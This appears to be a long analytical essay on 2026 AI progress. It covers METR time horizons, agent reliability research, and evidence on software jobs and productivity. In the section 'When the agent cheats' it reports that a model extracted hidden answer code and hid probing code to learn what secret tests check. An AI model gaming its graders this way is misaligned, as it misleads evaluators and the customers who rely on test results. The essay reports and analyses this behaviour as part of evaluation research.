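P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 80% where (*t*/*h*)^*k* equals 1/4, so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on *k*.

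A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50 percent on each. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

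### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The result caused alarm online, and Gary Marcus replied within days. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he called Claude Code "a real advance" and Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors", and accepted that Mythos could solve basically all of METR's tasks at the 50% level. He conceded these points about capability but retracted nothing, arguing that the key problem with generative AI had been reliability and that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% "does not address reliable performance".

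Marcus said METR's existing tasks would still leave plenty of headroom if one demanded 80% success, and more at 95%. The published figures support him:

| Model | Added to METR's graph | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
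| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 |

The forum user tdko collected the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reported the 80% figure for Mythos. The first three rows come from METR's older set of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, the 50% horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little.

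Part of the gap in the table may also come from the choice of curve in the statistical model. In March, METR (2026) published a researcher's review of the model's assumptions, which found that most reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizons of recent AI models and often raise their 80% horizons.

Marcus was also right that no one had data for 95% or 99% reliability. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty grader, even a perfect agent cannot score above 99%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds for Opus 4.5 and about four minutes for Mythos, assuming Mythos's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours. METR has not observed either figure, since both are calculated from the formula for the curve.

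Marcus had more respect for METR's research than for the reaction to it. In an earlier critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and Ernest Davis wrote that researchers had done some of the work "with exemplary care", but that the premise was flawed and METR's publicity went well beyond the findings. In the May essay, he predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can do.

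### When the agent cheats

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it gave only a lower limit for Mythos. In June 2026, it had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests would check.

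The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, although METR said their review did not change its conclusions.

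The first row is the most relevant to someone who wants to depend on an agent. A customer who asks for a working program and receives one that merely passes the tests may not discover the problem until later. The third row shows how capable the same behavior can appear under automatic grading.

### Four parts of reliability

Marcus means by reliability a high rate of success. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton were more interested in how an agent fails. In a paper they first released in February 2026, they borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measurements. The examples below are based on invented ones in the paper:

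| Part | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | An airline's agent approves a refund request three times and denies the identical request twice |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools break, data formats change or users reword a request | An agent books the wrong flight because the customer wrote "Friday AM" |
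| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher when it is right | A code reviewer is right 55% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure |
| Safety | Whether the agent keeps to the rules, and how much harm its failures do | An agent permanently deletes shared documents |

The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The team tested them on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and working with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent did every task five times. The team then reworded the requests as a hurried person might type them, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

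Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, by the software company causaLens, reports that in the February data, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, while overall reliability, which leaves out safety, rose by 0.03. For the final version, Rabanser and colleagues added newer models and corrected a mistake in how they had calculated one kind of consistency. They still found that reliability had barely improved on GAIA, though it had improved moderately on τ-bench.

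The measurements gave mixed results. Agents handled broken tools well, but rewording a request still caused errors in many of them. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their average accuracy. They did not become much more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The Princeton team designed the measurements behind its overall reliability score to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails the same questions every time counts as consistent. On the team's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent answers 79.2% of questions correctly and has a reliability score of 0.84, while another agent answers only 25.7% correctly and scores 0.82. No customer would call the second agent reliable, since it gets about three in four questions wrong. The overall score can therefore rise only slightly even if the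 reliability that Marcus has in mind rises a lot.

Comparing yearly gains also exaggerates how much more slowly reliability has improved than accuracy, because reliability scores started much closer to the maximum. The least accurate agent on the GAIA page gets 12.9% of questions right and has a reliability score of 0.69. Between that agent and the most accurate one, the error rate falls by about three quarters, and the gap between the reliability score and the maximum falls by about half. Reliability has still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than the sevenfold difference in yearly gains suggests.

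The most worrying result on the page is that the most accurate agent was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2 did no better as an airline agent, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. If an agent that fails 20 tasks out of 100 could flag its failures, a person would have to check only those 20 instead of all 100. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

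The evidence from Rabanser's team is limited to two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The team had not yet tested products such as Claude Code, which had nearly doubled one model's score on CORE-Bench. Flawed tests also caused some of the apparent unreliability. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. When Rabanser's team dropped those tasks, nearly every agent became more predictable.

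### Why errors do not simply multiply

Multiplying the success rates of single steps seems to show that any agent that makes occasional mistakes will fail at long tasks. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For a 20-step task, the chance of success is 36% if each step succeeds 95% of the time, 82% at 99%, and about 98% at 99.9%.

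LeCun's argument about accumulating errors depends on the same multiplication. The web-automation company TinyFish called the calculation "directionally right" in its magazine, noting that even a 99% success rate per step leaves only about a 50% chance of completing 70 steps without an error. But it also objected that no one has measured a single success rate that would apply to every step.

The calculation also leaves out error correction. If an agent makes an error in 5% of its steps but notices and corrects nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.5% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to about 90%.

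METR's results do not fit the simple calculation either. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's data the ratio is closer to a fifth, and for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. On the fitted curves, agents fail at short tasks and succeed at long ones more often than the calculation predicts.

GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours are a further reason for doubt. If every such task were a coin toss, an agent that attempted each one six times would succeed every time on only one task in 64. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, whereas random slips would have been spread much more evenly. This suggests that GPT-5 lacked some skill or knowledge those tasks required, or that the tasks were faulty. That pattern helps users who can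 learn which tasks to avoid, but the confidence scores suggest that the agents will not be much help in identifying them.

### A delay or a barrier

*AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay in the magazine *Arachne*, separates the claim that AI is unreliable now from the claim that it will remain so. METR's and Princeton's results both support the first claim. The second is much harder to establish, because success at the stricter standard has also been rising.

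From o3 to Mythos, the 80% horizon grew about ninefold, while the 50% horizon grew at least tenfold. Mythos can complete tasks with 80% reliability that are about as long as those GPT-5 could complete with 50% reliability nine months earlier. By these figures, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by less than a year. Marcus himself wrote that the 80% graph has the same general shape as the 50% graph. According to Blockchain.News, Mythos reached an 80% horizon in May that the median forecaster had not expected until the end of 2026.

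Progress was uneven, however. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. Someone looking at the graph in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that reliability had stalled. tdko had already argued in August that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against a growth curve from *AI 2027* that reached four hours by the end of the year. The forecast missed its date, but the best 80% horizon had passed three hours by May.

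METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. It estimated that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, and if the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon would still reach 16 hours, but nearly three years after the 50% horizon did. However, nobody has tested the shape of the curve at 99%, and Marcus warned against extending such trends indefinitely. He pointed out that a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep doubling it until college.

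The Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan considered the same possibility in *New Paper*, the post that announced their work. They noted that a straight-line projection of their data would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they rejected it because they expected each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They thought agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it stopped mattering how they failed, and they did not think language models were on track for that. But they called their findings tentative and listed ways they could be wrong.

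Their assumption is compatible with a delay. An agent that is right 90% of the time needs two tenfold reductions in its error rate to reach 99.9% and four to reach 99.999%. That would take two to four years at one reduction per year, but 20 to 40 years at one per decade, which people might reasonably call a barrier. The disagreement is therefore about how long one reduction takes, which neither graph measures.

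Measuring the delay between the 50% and 99% horizons would require testing successive models on the same large set of short tasks, with carefully checked graders. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row on independently chosen tasks. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. If the delay stayed constant or shrank from one model to the next, Marcus's objection would be about how soon agents become reliable. If it kept growing, or the 99% horizon stayed at a few minutes while the 50% horizon went from days to weeks, he would have good evidence of a barrier.

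The tasks would also have to resemble ordinary work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that agents did worse on messier tasks or when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that no model in METR's original 2025 study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old. Repeating the comparison with current models, and having them predict beforehand which tasks they would fail, would show whether the rise in the 80% horizon extends to work that no program can grade.

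## The dispute over impact

Software engineering is the best available test of whether AI capabilities can rise quickly while their effects on work and output stay moderate. Programmers adopted AI agents faster than most other workers, few regulations slow them down, and much of their work is publicly recorded. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argued that if better models have not caused mass layoffs among programmers, most other professions should be even safer.

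### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers: deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means finding out what users need and specifying what to build. Executing means designing and writing the program. Delivering includes testing it, fitting it into other systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility for what it does. Engineers move back and forth between these layers during a project. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has compressed only the executing layer.

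If a hospital wants a new booking system, an AI agent may write most of the code in an afternoon. But people who understand both the hospital and the program still have to find out whether two clinics can share a waiting list, and take responsibility if appointments disappear.

The essay argues that writing code was never the main constraint, and part of its evidence is a 2019 paper on developers at Microsoft. The paper summarized earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. That range is too wide to be strong evidence. If coding were instant, a team at 9% would be only about 10% faster, but a team at 61% would be more than two and a half times as fast.

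Supervising agents also takes time. In logs that open-source developers volunteered to share, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' saved work. Simon Willison, who uses coding agents heavily, has said that supervising them leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect better models to remove the need for people to make decisions and take responsibility for what is delivered. They argue that once AI can make a certain decision, every company can delegate it, so people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage. They also think today's AI is too unreliable for a team to ship important code that nobody has tested or understood. Even if AI became reliable enough, they say, societies could use laws and shared norms to keep people accountable.

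This last argument is partly a recommendation, since a society can choose whether to keep people in charge of software. A company with a cheaper, less careful rival will feel pressure to supervise less. Narayanan and Kapoor think stories about unsupervised agents deleting databases make the news because such carelessness is unusual. But they acknowledge that nobody has good data on how often people leave agents poorly supervised in high-stakes work, and they call this one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

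### Layoffs and hiring

Several companies have cited AI when cutting staff. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, founder of the payments company Block, attributed 4,000 layoffs to new ways of working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap's chief executive primarily blamed AI for about 1,000 layoffs in April, but an activist investor had been demanding lower costs. In addition, 150 of the jobs were in various roles in its augmented reality division. When reporters connected 3,000 job cuts at Intuit with its new AI contracts, the chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

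Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same mismatch in every such story about software engineers they examined, but they do not say how many they examined. They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. This supports their claim that AI is not yet doing the jobs that were cut. But the survey also shows that AI can affect employment before it works as hoped, since people lost their jobs because executives expected too much of it.

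Official filings appear to show almost no effect of AI on layoffs. In March 2025, New York began asking companies that gave notice of mass layoffs to check a box if "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none checked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, in a filing that covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. The data come from one state and rely on companies to report their own motives. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some companies may have found the question ambiguous or feared the consequences of checking the box.

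The essay itself explains a more basic weakness of the filings as evidence. Firing experienced staff is expensive and destroys knowledge that a company needs to use AI well. A company can instead leave posts empty as people quit, and research suggests that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring. If so, layoff filings would miss most of the effect.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper by Federal Reserve economists, who estimated that the number of software engineers in the United States has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If employment grew 2% a year instead of 5%, for example, there would be about 8% fewer jobs after three years than without AI.

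The estimate depends on how well the economists judged what would have happened without AI. It also leaves out self-employment, so some of the missing employees may be running their own businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think software employment is probably healthier than the estimate indicates. Even so, the estimate is the clearest sign in their own evidence that AI has already kept some people from getting software jobs, though those people did not lose jobs they already had.

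The strongest contrary evidence concerns beginners, whom slower hiring should hurt most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists who track young workers in a Stanford project, reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they were not describing a general collapse.

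AI is a plausible cause of the gap because it is good at the small, well-specified tasks that companies often give to beginners. But companies that hired too many people during the pandemic, as Block seems to have done, would have reduced entry-level hiring anyway. If AI is responsible, the gap should widen as the tools improve and be larger at companies that use them heavily. A gap caused by pandemic overhiring should fade instead.

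A March 2026 Federal Reserve report, described in Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026), fits either explanation. It found no general fall in job postings in industries that use AI heavily, but warned that the effects might be concentrated in particular occupations or groups. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect individual careers to be unstable, with seniority affecting who gains and who loses, even if total demand for engineers stays strong.

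They think demand for programmers may even rise, because people want much more software when it gets cheaper, unlike food, and someone has to oversee its production. Programming jobs in the United States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions today while programming tools kept improving. This history is encouraging but only a rough guide, because those tools did not write programs from a plain description.

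### Writing code and shipping it

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for a bottleneck. The study covers more than 100,000 developers and combines public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. It compares each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

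The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code; and agents that complete tasks on their own. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program.

| Tool | Lines of code changed | Commits | Projects worked on | Releases |
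|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside a developer | +741% | +109% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents working alone | +658% | +34% | +14% | not measured |
| Sum, before rounding | +1,628% | +179% | +53% | +30% |

Accounts of the study often give different figures because they draw on different parts of this table. The "eightfold" increase is the 741% rise in lines of code among developers who worked alongside an agent. The 180% increase in "coding activity" reported by MIT Sloan is the rise in commits for all three tools together. The 30% increase in releases adds together the effects of autocomplete and of agents working alongside a developer.

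Narayanan and Kapoor compare the eightfold rise in code with the 30% rise in releases, but the matching figure for releases is 20%, which makes their contrast slightly stronger. The sums also do not describe what any one group of developers gained, because the autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent estimates come from 2025.

Lines of code exaggerate the gain, since agents tend to write longer programs than people. Commits are a better measure, but they may rise after a developer adopts a new tool simply because a busy project is beginning. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had started using Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if busy periods explain all of that increase, they cannot explain most of the 109% rise among agent users.

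The estimate for releases is less certain. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's and GitHub's agents. The people who chose Claude Code may already have been more skilled.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which every stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fitted the model to the autocomplete figures and found that the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Using their fitted values and keeping human effort fixed, a stage that receives *x* times as much input produces *y* times as much output, where

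*y* = (0.75/*x*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With autocomplete, developers changed about 3.3 times as many lines. For an increase of that size, the formula predicts that they would change about 1.5 times as many files, which is close to the measured rise of 51%. However large the increase at one stage, the formula never predicts more than a 1.6-fold increase at the next. Applied five times, from lines of code up to releases, it predicts a gain of only about 9%, and unlimited code would barely increase that.

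These figures fit the sandwich argument, but they also suggest that agents do more than shorten the middle stage. Agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the 9% ceiling that the model sets for gains from extra code alone. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at later stages, for example by preparing changes for review on their own. They call their model highly stylized, and the agent users may differ from the autocomplete users of 2022, so the ceiling is only a rough guide.

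They also expect that the gap between code and releases "may narrow over time" as AI takes over more of the later work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the study to support their argument, do not think the outer layers can be compressed much further.

The study's results for developers end in December 2025, around the time Karpathy thought coding agents had begun to work. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The study cannot show whether the gain in releases later matched the gain in commits.

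App stores provide somewhat newer evidence. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people also have limited time for apps. They see more room for growth in software that companies build for their own use, which app store data don't cover.

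### Adoption, revenue and productivity

Companies have adopted AI quickly but do not use it much. Klement's *High hopes* describes a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of companies used AI, and the British share rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% in January 2026. But average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over three years and expected a further 1.4% over the next three.

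These are executives' impressions, and their forecasts may be as unreliable as the expectations that led some of them to cut staff early. Their low estimate of past gains is more credible, because executives who had paid for AI had little reason to understate its benefits.

By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reported that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualized 8,400%. At that rate, revenue would grow about 45% a month and be 85 times higher after a year. No company can sustain that for long, and an annualized figure may reflect only a few exceptional months.

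Growth like this is hard to explain if customers find the product useless, and it is evidence against the view that businesses would be slow to buy AI. But Anthropic's revenue is an expense for its customers, so it raises productivity in the wider economy only if those customers produce more or spend less elsewhere.

National statistics showed no clear productivity boom by the end of 2025. Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* reported that output per hour in the United States grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the fourth quarter, compared with about 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, showed growth of only 0.2% over the year.

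### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, is the best-known author of a low forecast. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. (Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.)

His method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For the share, according to Inc. Russia, he thought that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the American economy. He assumed, based on how electricity and computers spread, that companies would automate a quarter of that work within ten years, or 5% of all work. A gain of 0.66% from 5% of tasks implies an average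 saving of about 13%.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on how widely companies adopt AI. If companies automated the full 20% with the same savings, the gain would be about 2.6%. If the average saving also rose to 50%, the gain would be 10%.

In a series of questions about AI that he posted in October 2026, Acemoglu conceded that "there is no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities." He added that in pursuing these capabilities, AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. Gans (2026) reprinted the questions word for word in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, a paper Acemoglu wrote with David Autor and Simon Johnson earlier that year, likewise calls AI's capacity to automate work "substantial".

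He may also have admitted surprise. According to Inc. Russia, he wrote in a July 2026 essay that models had advanced faster than he and other experts expected. This is a Russian paraphrase, so it is unclear how strongly he put it.

Acemoglu has not raised his estimate. In June 2026 he put it at roughly 0.55% over the next decade, equivalent to 1% or 1.5% of GDP, in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. In the July essay he kept the 5% figure but called it "no more than a guesstimate", as Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* reported. His reason, according to Inc. Russia's summary, is that few applications are easy to adopt and also change how companies produce things.

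This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain why his final figure is still 5%. If the models have exceeded his assumptions, the share of work they could automate should now be above 20%. To keep the final figure at 5%, he must expect companies to automate less than a quarter of that work, unless the figure was too rough for faster progress to change it.

Acemoglu's own experience helps explain his caution. He has used Dragon, a dictation program, since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. That year's version was already 95% accurate, according to Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), and a recent one is claimed to be 99% accurate. But the remaining errors can change the meaning of a sentence, so he still has to reread every email, much as the delivery layer in software still requires a person.

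Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for truly huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". He does not think AGI is near. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that a job combines many kinds of task, and his example is an X-ray technician, who also takes patients' histories and coordinates with colleagues. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative quoted him calling the marketing of agents as replacements for people "just a losing proposition".

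He published the July essay in a magazine from Microsoft AI, as Rediff noted, and the division's chief executive promoted it. Microsoft sells AI, so it has its own reasons to reassure workers. This does not make his numbers wrong, and he had given them two years earlier.

### What would count against slow impact

Acemoglu's forecast has the clearest thresholds. It would be wrong if by 2034 AI had replaced well over 5% of work or added well over 1.5% to GDP. Huxiu's summary of the July essay applies the 5% to the *next* ten years, which would move the deadline to 2036. The fairer date is 2034, because a forecast can't be tested if its deadline moves each time it is restated.

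Productivity statistics could reveal a large error in Acemoglu's forecast but cannot confirm that it is right. An extra 1.5% of GDP over a decade is about 0.15% a year, and the two productivity figures for late 2025 differ by more than ten times that amount. A boom would be easier to see. If AI added a percentage point to annual productivity growth for two years, the gain would exceed his forecast for the decade. The executives in Yotzov's survey forecast a smaller gain of 1.4% at their companies by early 2029. If they achieve it and other companies match it, AI will have produced nearly as large a gain in three years as Acemoglu expects in ten.

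Narayanan and Kapoor's only test with a date is still whether strong AGI arrives by late 2035, which comes from their joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors. Both camps expect AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, so the lack of mass layoffs so far is little evidence for either view over the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made predictions about software engineering without giving dates. They reject the claim that mass layoffs will follow once capabilities cross some threshold, and in *What will be left for us to work on?* Narayanan denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. They also said they would bet against people without engineering skills taking over most software production. A sustained fall in the number of engineers while companies produced much more software would contradict them, especially if it continued through healthy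 economic growth. Slower growth in engineering jobs would not, since they already accept it.

Their sandwich model also implies that releases should keep lagging far behind code. Repeating Demirer's study with data from 2026 and 2027 would test this before the longer deadlines arrive. If releases were rising almost as fast as commits, and the new programs had users, agents would be getting through the layers that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to hold them back. They have not said how small the gap would have to be for them to give up the model.

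## How much the acknowledgments prove

Few people can judge for themselves whether a new AI system is a real advance, so many rely on experts. Praise from a known critic tends to impress them more than praise from an enthusiast, and for good reason. An enthusiast welcomes almost every new system, so their praise is little evidence that the latest one is an advance. When a longtime critic of language models praises one, they risk disappointing allies and giving opponents something to quote. Lawyers call such a remark a statement against interest, and it is less likely to come from loyalty or hype.

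### Putting numbers on a concession

Bayes' rule gives how much a critic's praise should change an outsider's mind about an advance. The outsider multiplies their initial odds that the advance is real by the chance that the critic would praise a real advance, divided by the chance that the critic would praise an overrated one.

All the figures in this example are invented. The outsider starts at even odds, or 1 to 1, that an advance is real. The critic would publicly praise a real advance with probability 0.4 and an overrated one with probability 0.05. Since 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, the critic's praise moves the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Now suppose the critic gains something from praising the system and would praise an overrated one with probability 0.2. The same praise then moves the odds only to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

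Some of the skeptics had something to gain from their acknowledgments. Marcus called Claude Code a vindication of his own theory, Chollet saw o3 partly as confirmation of his, and Carlini was about to join Anthropic. Knuth had no obvious stake in Claude's success. A stake does not make a statement false, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the statement just because a critic made it, so they have to rely more on the critic's arguments.

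A critic's reaction also matters less to someone who has already seen the evidence. For example, a reader who knows o3's score learns little more from hearing that it impressed Chollet. But a critic can still add information that a score leaves out. Kapoor's team had checked the disputed CORE-Bench answers by hand, and Knuth knew how hard his problem was because he had spent weeks on it.

### Several critics, one result

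If two critics of the first kind praise a system for unrelated reasons, the outsider can multiply twice and reach 64 to 1. But critics often react to the same event. Chollet and Carlini both reacted to o3's results on the ARC puzzles, and if those results are misleading, they may have misled both critics.

Suppose that one overrated system in ten produces a misleading test result, and that each critic praises such a system with probability 0.4, the same as for a real advance. Each critic praises the other nine only about 1% of the time. Each critic therefore still praises 5% of overrated systems, so praise from one critic still moves the odds to 8 to 1. But both critics now praise the same overrated system about 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their judgments were independent. Both praise a real advance 16% of the time, so the second critic's praise only raises the odds from 8 to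 1 to about 10 to 1.

Reporters weaken the evidence further by singling out the critics who changed their minds. If ten critics judge independently, each with the same invented probabilities, at least one will praise an overrated system about 40% of the time and a real advance more than 99% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds and learns only that some prominent critic has praised a system should therefore move to about 2.5 to 1 that the advance is real.

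If the reader then learns that the other nine said nothing, the odds become about 8 to 1 that the system is overrated, because a real advance should have convinced about four of the ten. That calculation assumes that all ten examined the system and that the nine who said nothing were unimpressed. They may have been busy or reluctant to admit a mistake, so their silence is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

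Any list of acknowledgments omits critics who saw nothing to acknowledge. Stories about AI progress can have a similar bias, because a skeptic who changed his mind makes a good opening. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) begins with Chollet and his reputation as "a bit of an AI bear", and 80,000 Hours began its July 2026 episode on AGI forecasts with Karpathy's reversal. Both were reasonable choices, but a critic who looked at the same systems and kept his opinion would rarely appear in the opening.

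### People who expected fast progress were surprised too

Rapid progress also surprised people who weren't skeptics. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, published her predictions for the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She expected the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year to be 24 hours. The record was then just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would lead to somewhat under 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure in case the trend had sped up. She put a 20% chance on a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on one above about 40.

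By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she explained that METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. No model had yet beaten her forecast, which was twice that, but ten months remained. Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, though only four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

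She warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Timothy Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. In May, METR could say only that Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a clearer test of Cotra's January predictions. She had expected a top score of 169 by the end of December, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in early November.

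In August she checked ten other predictions for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She noted that she had chosen milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

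Experts had made similar mistakes before. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores, and both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) guessed too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low. Planned Obsolescence reported in August 2023 that progress in language models had surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023.

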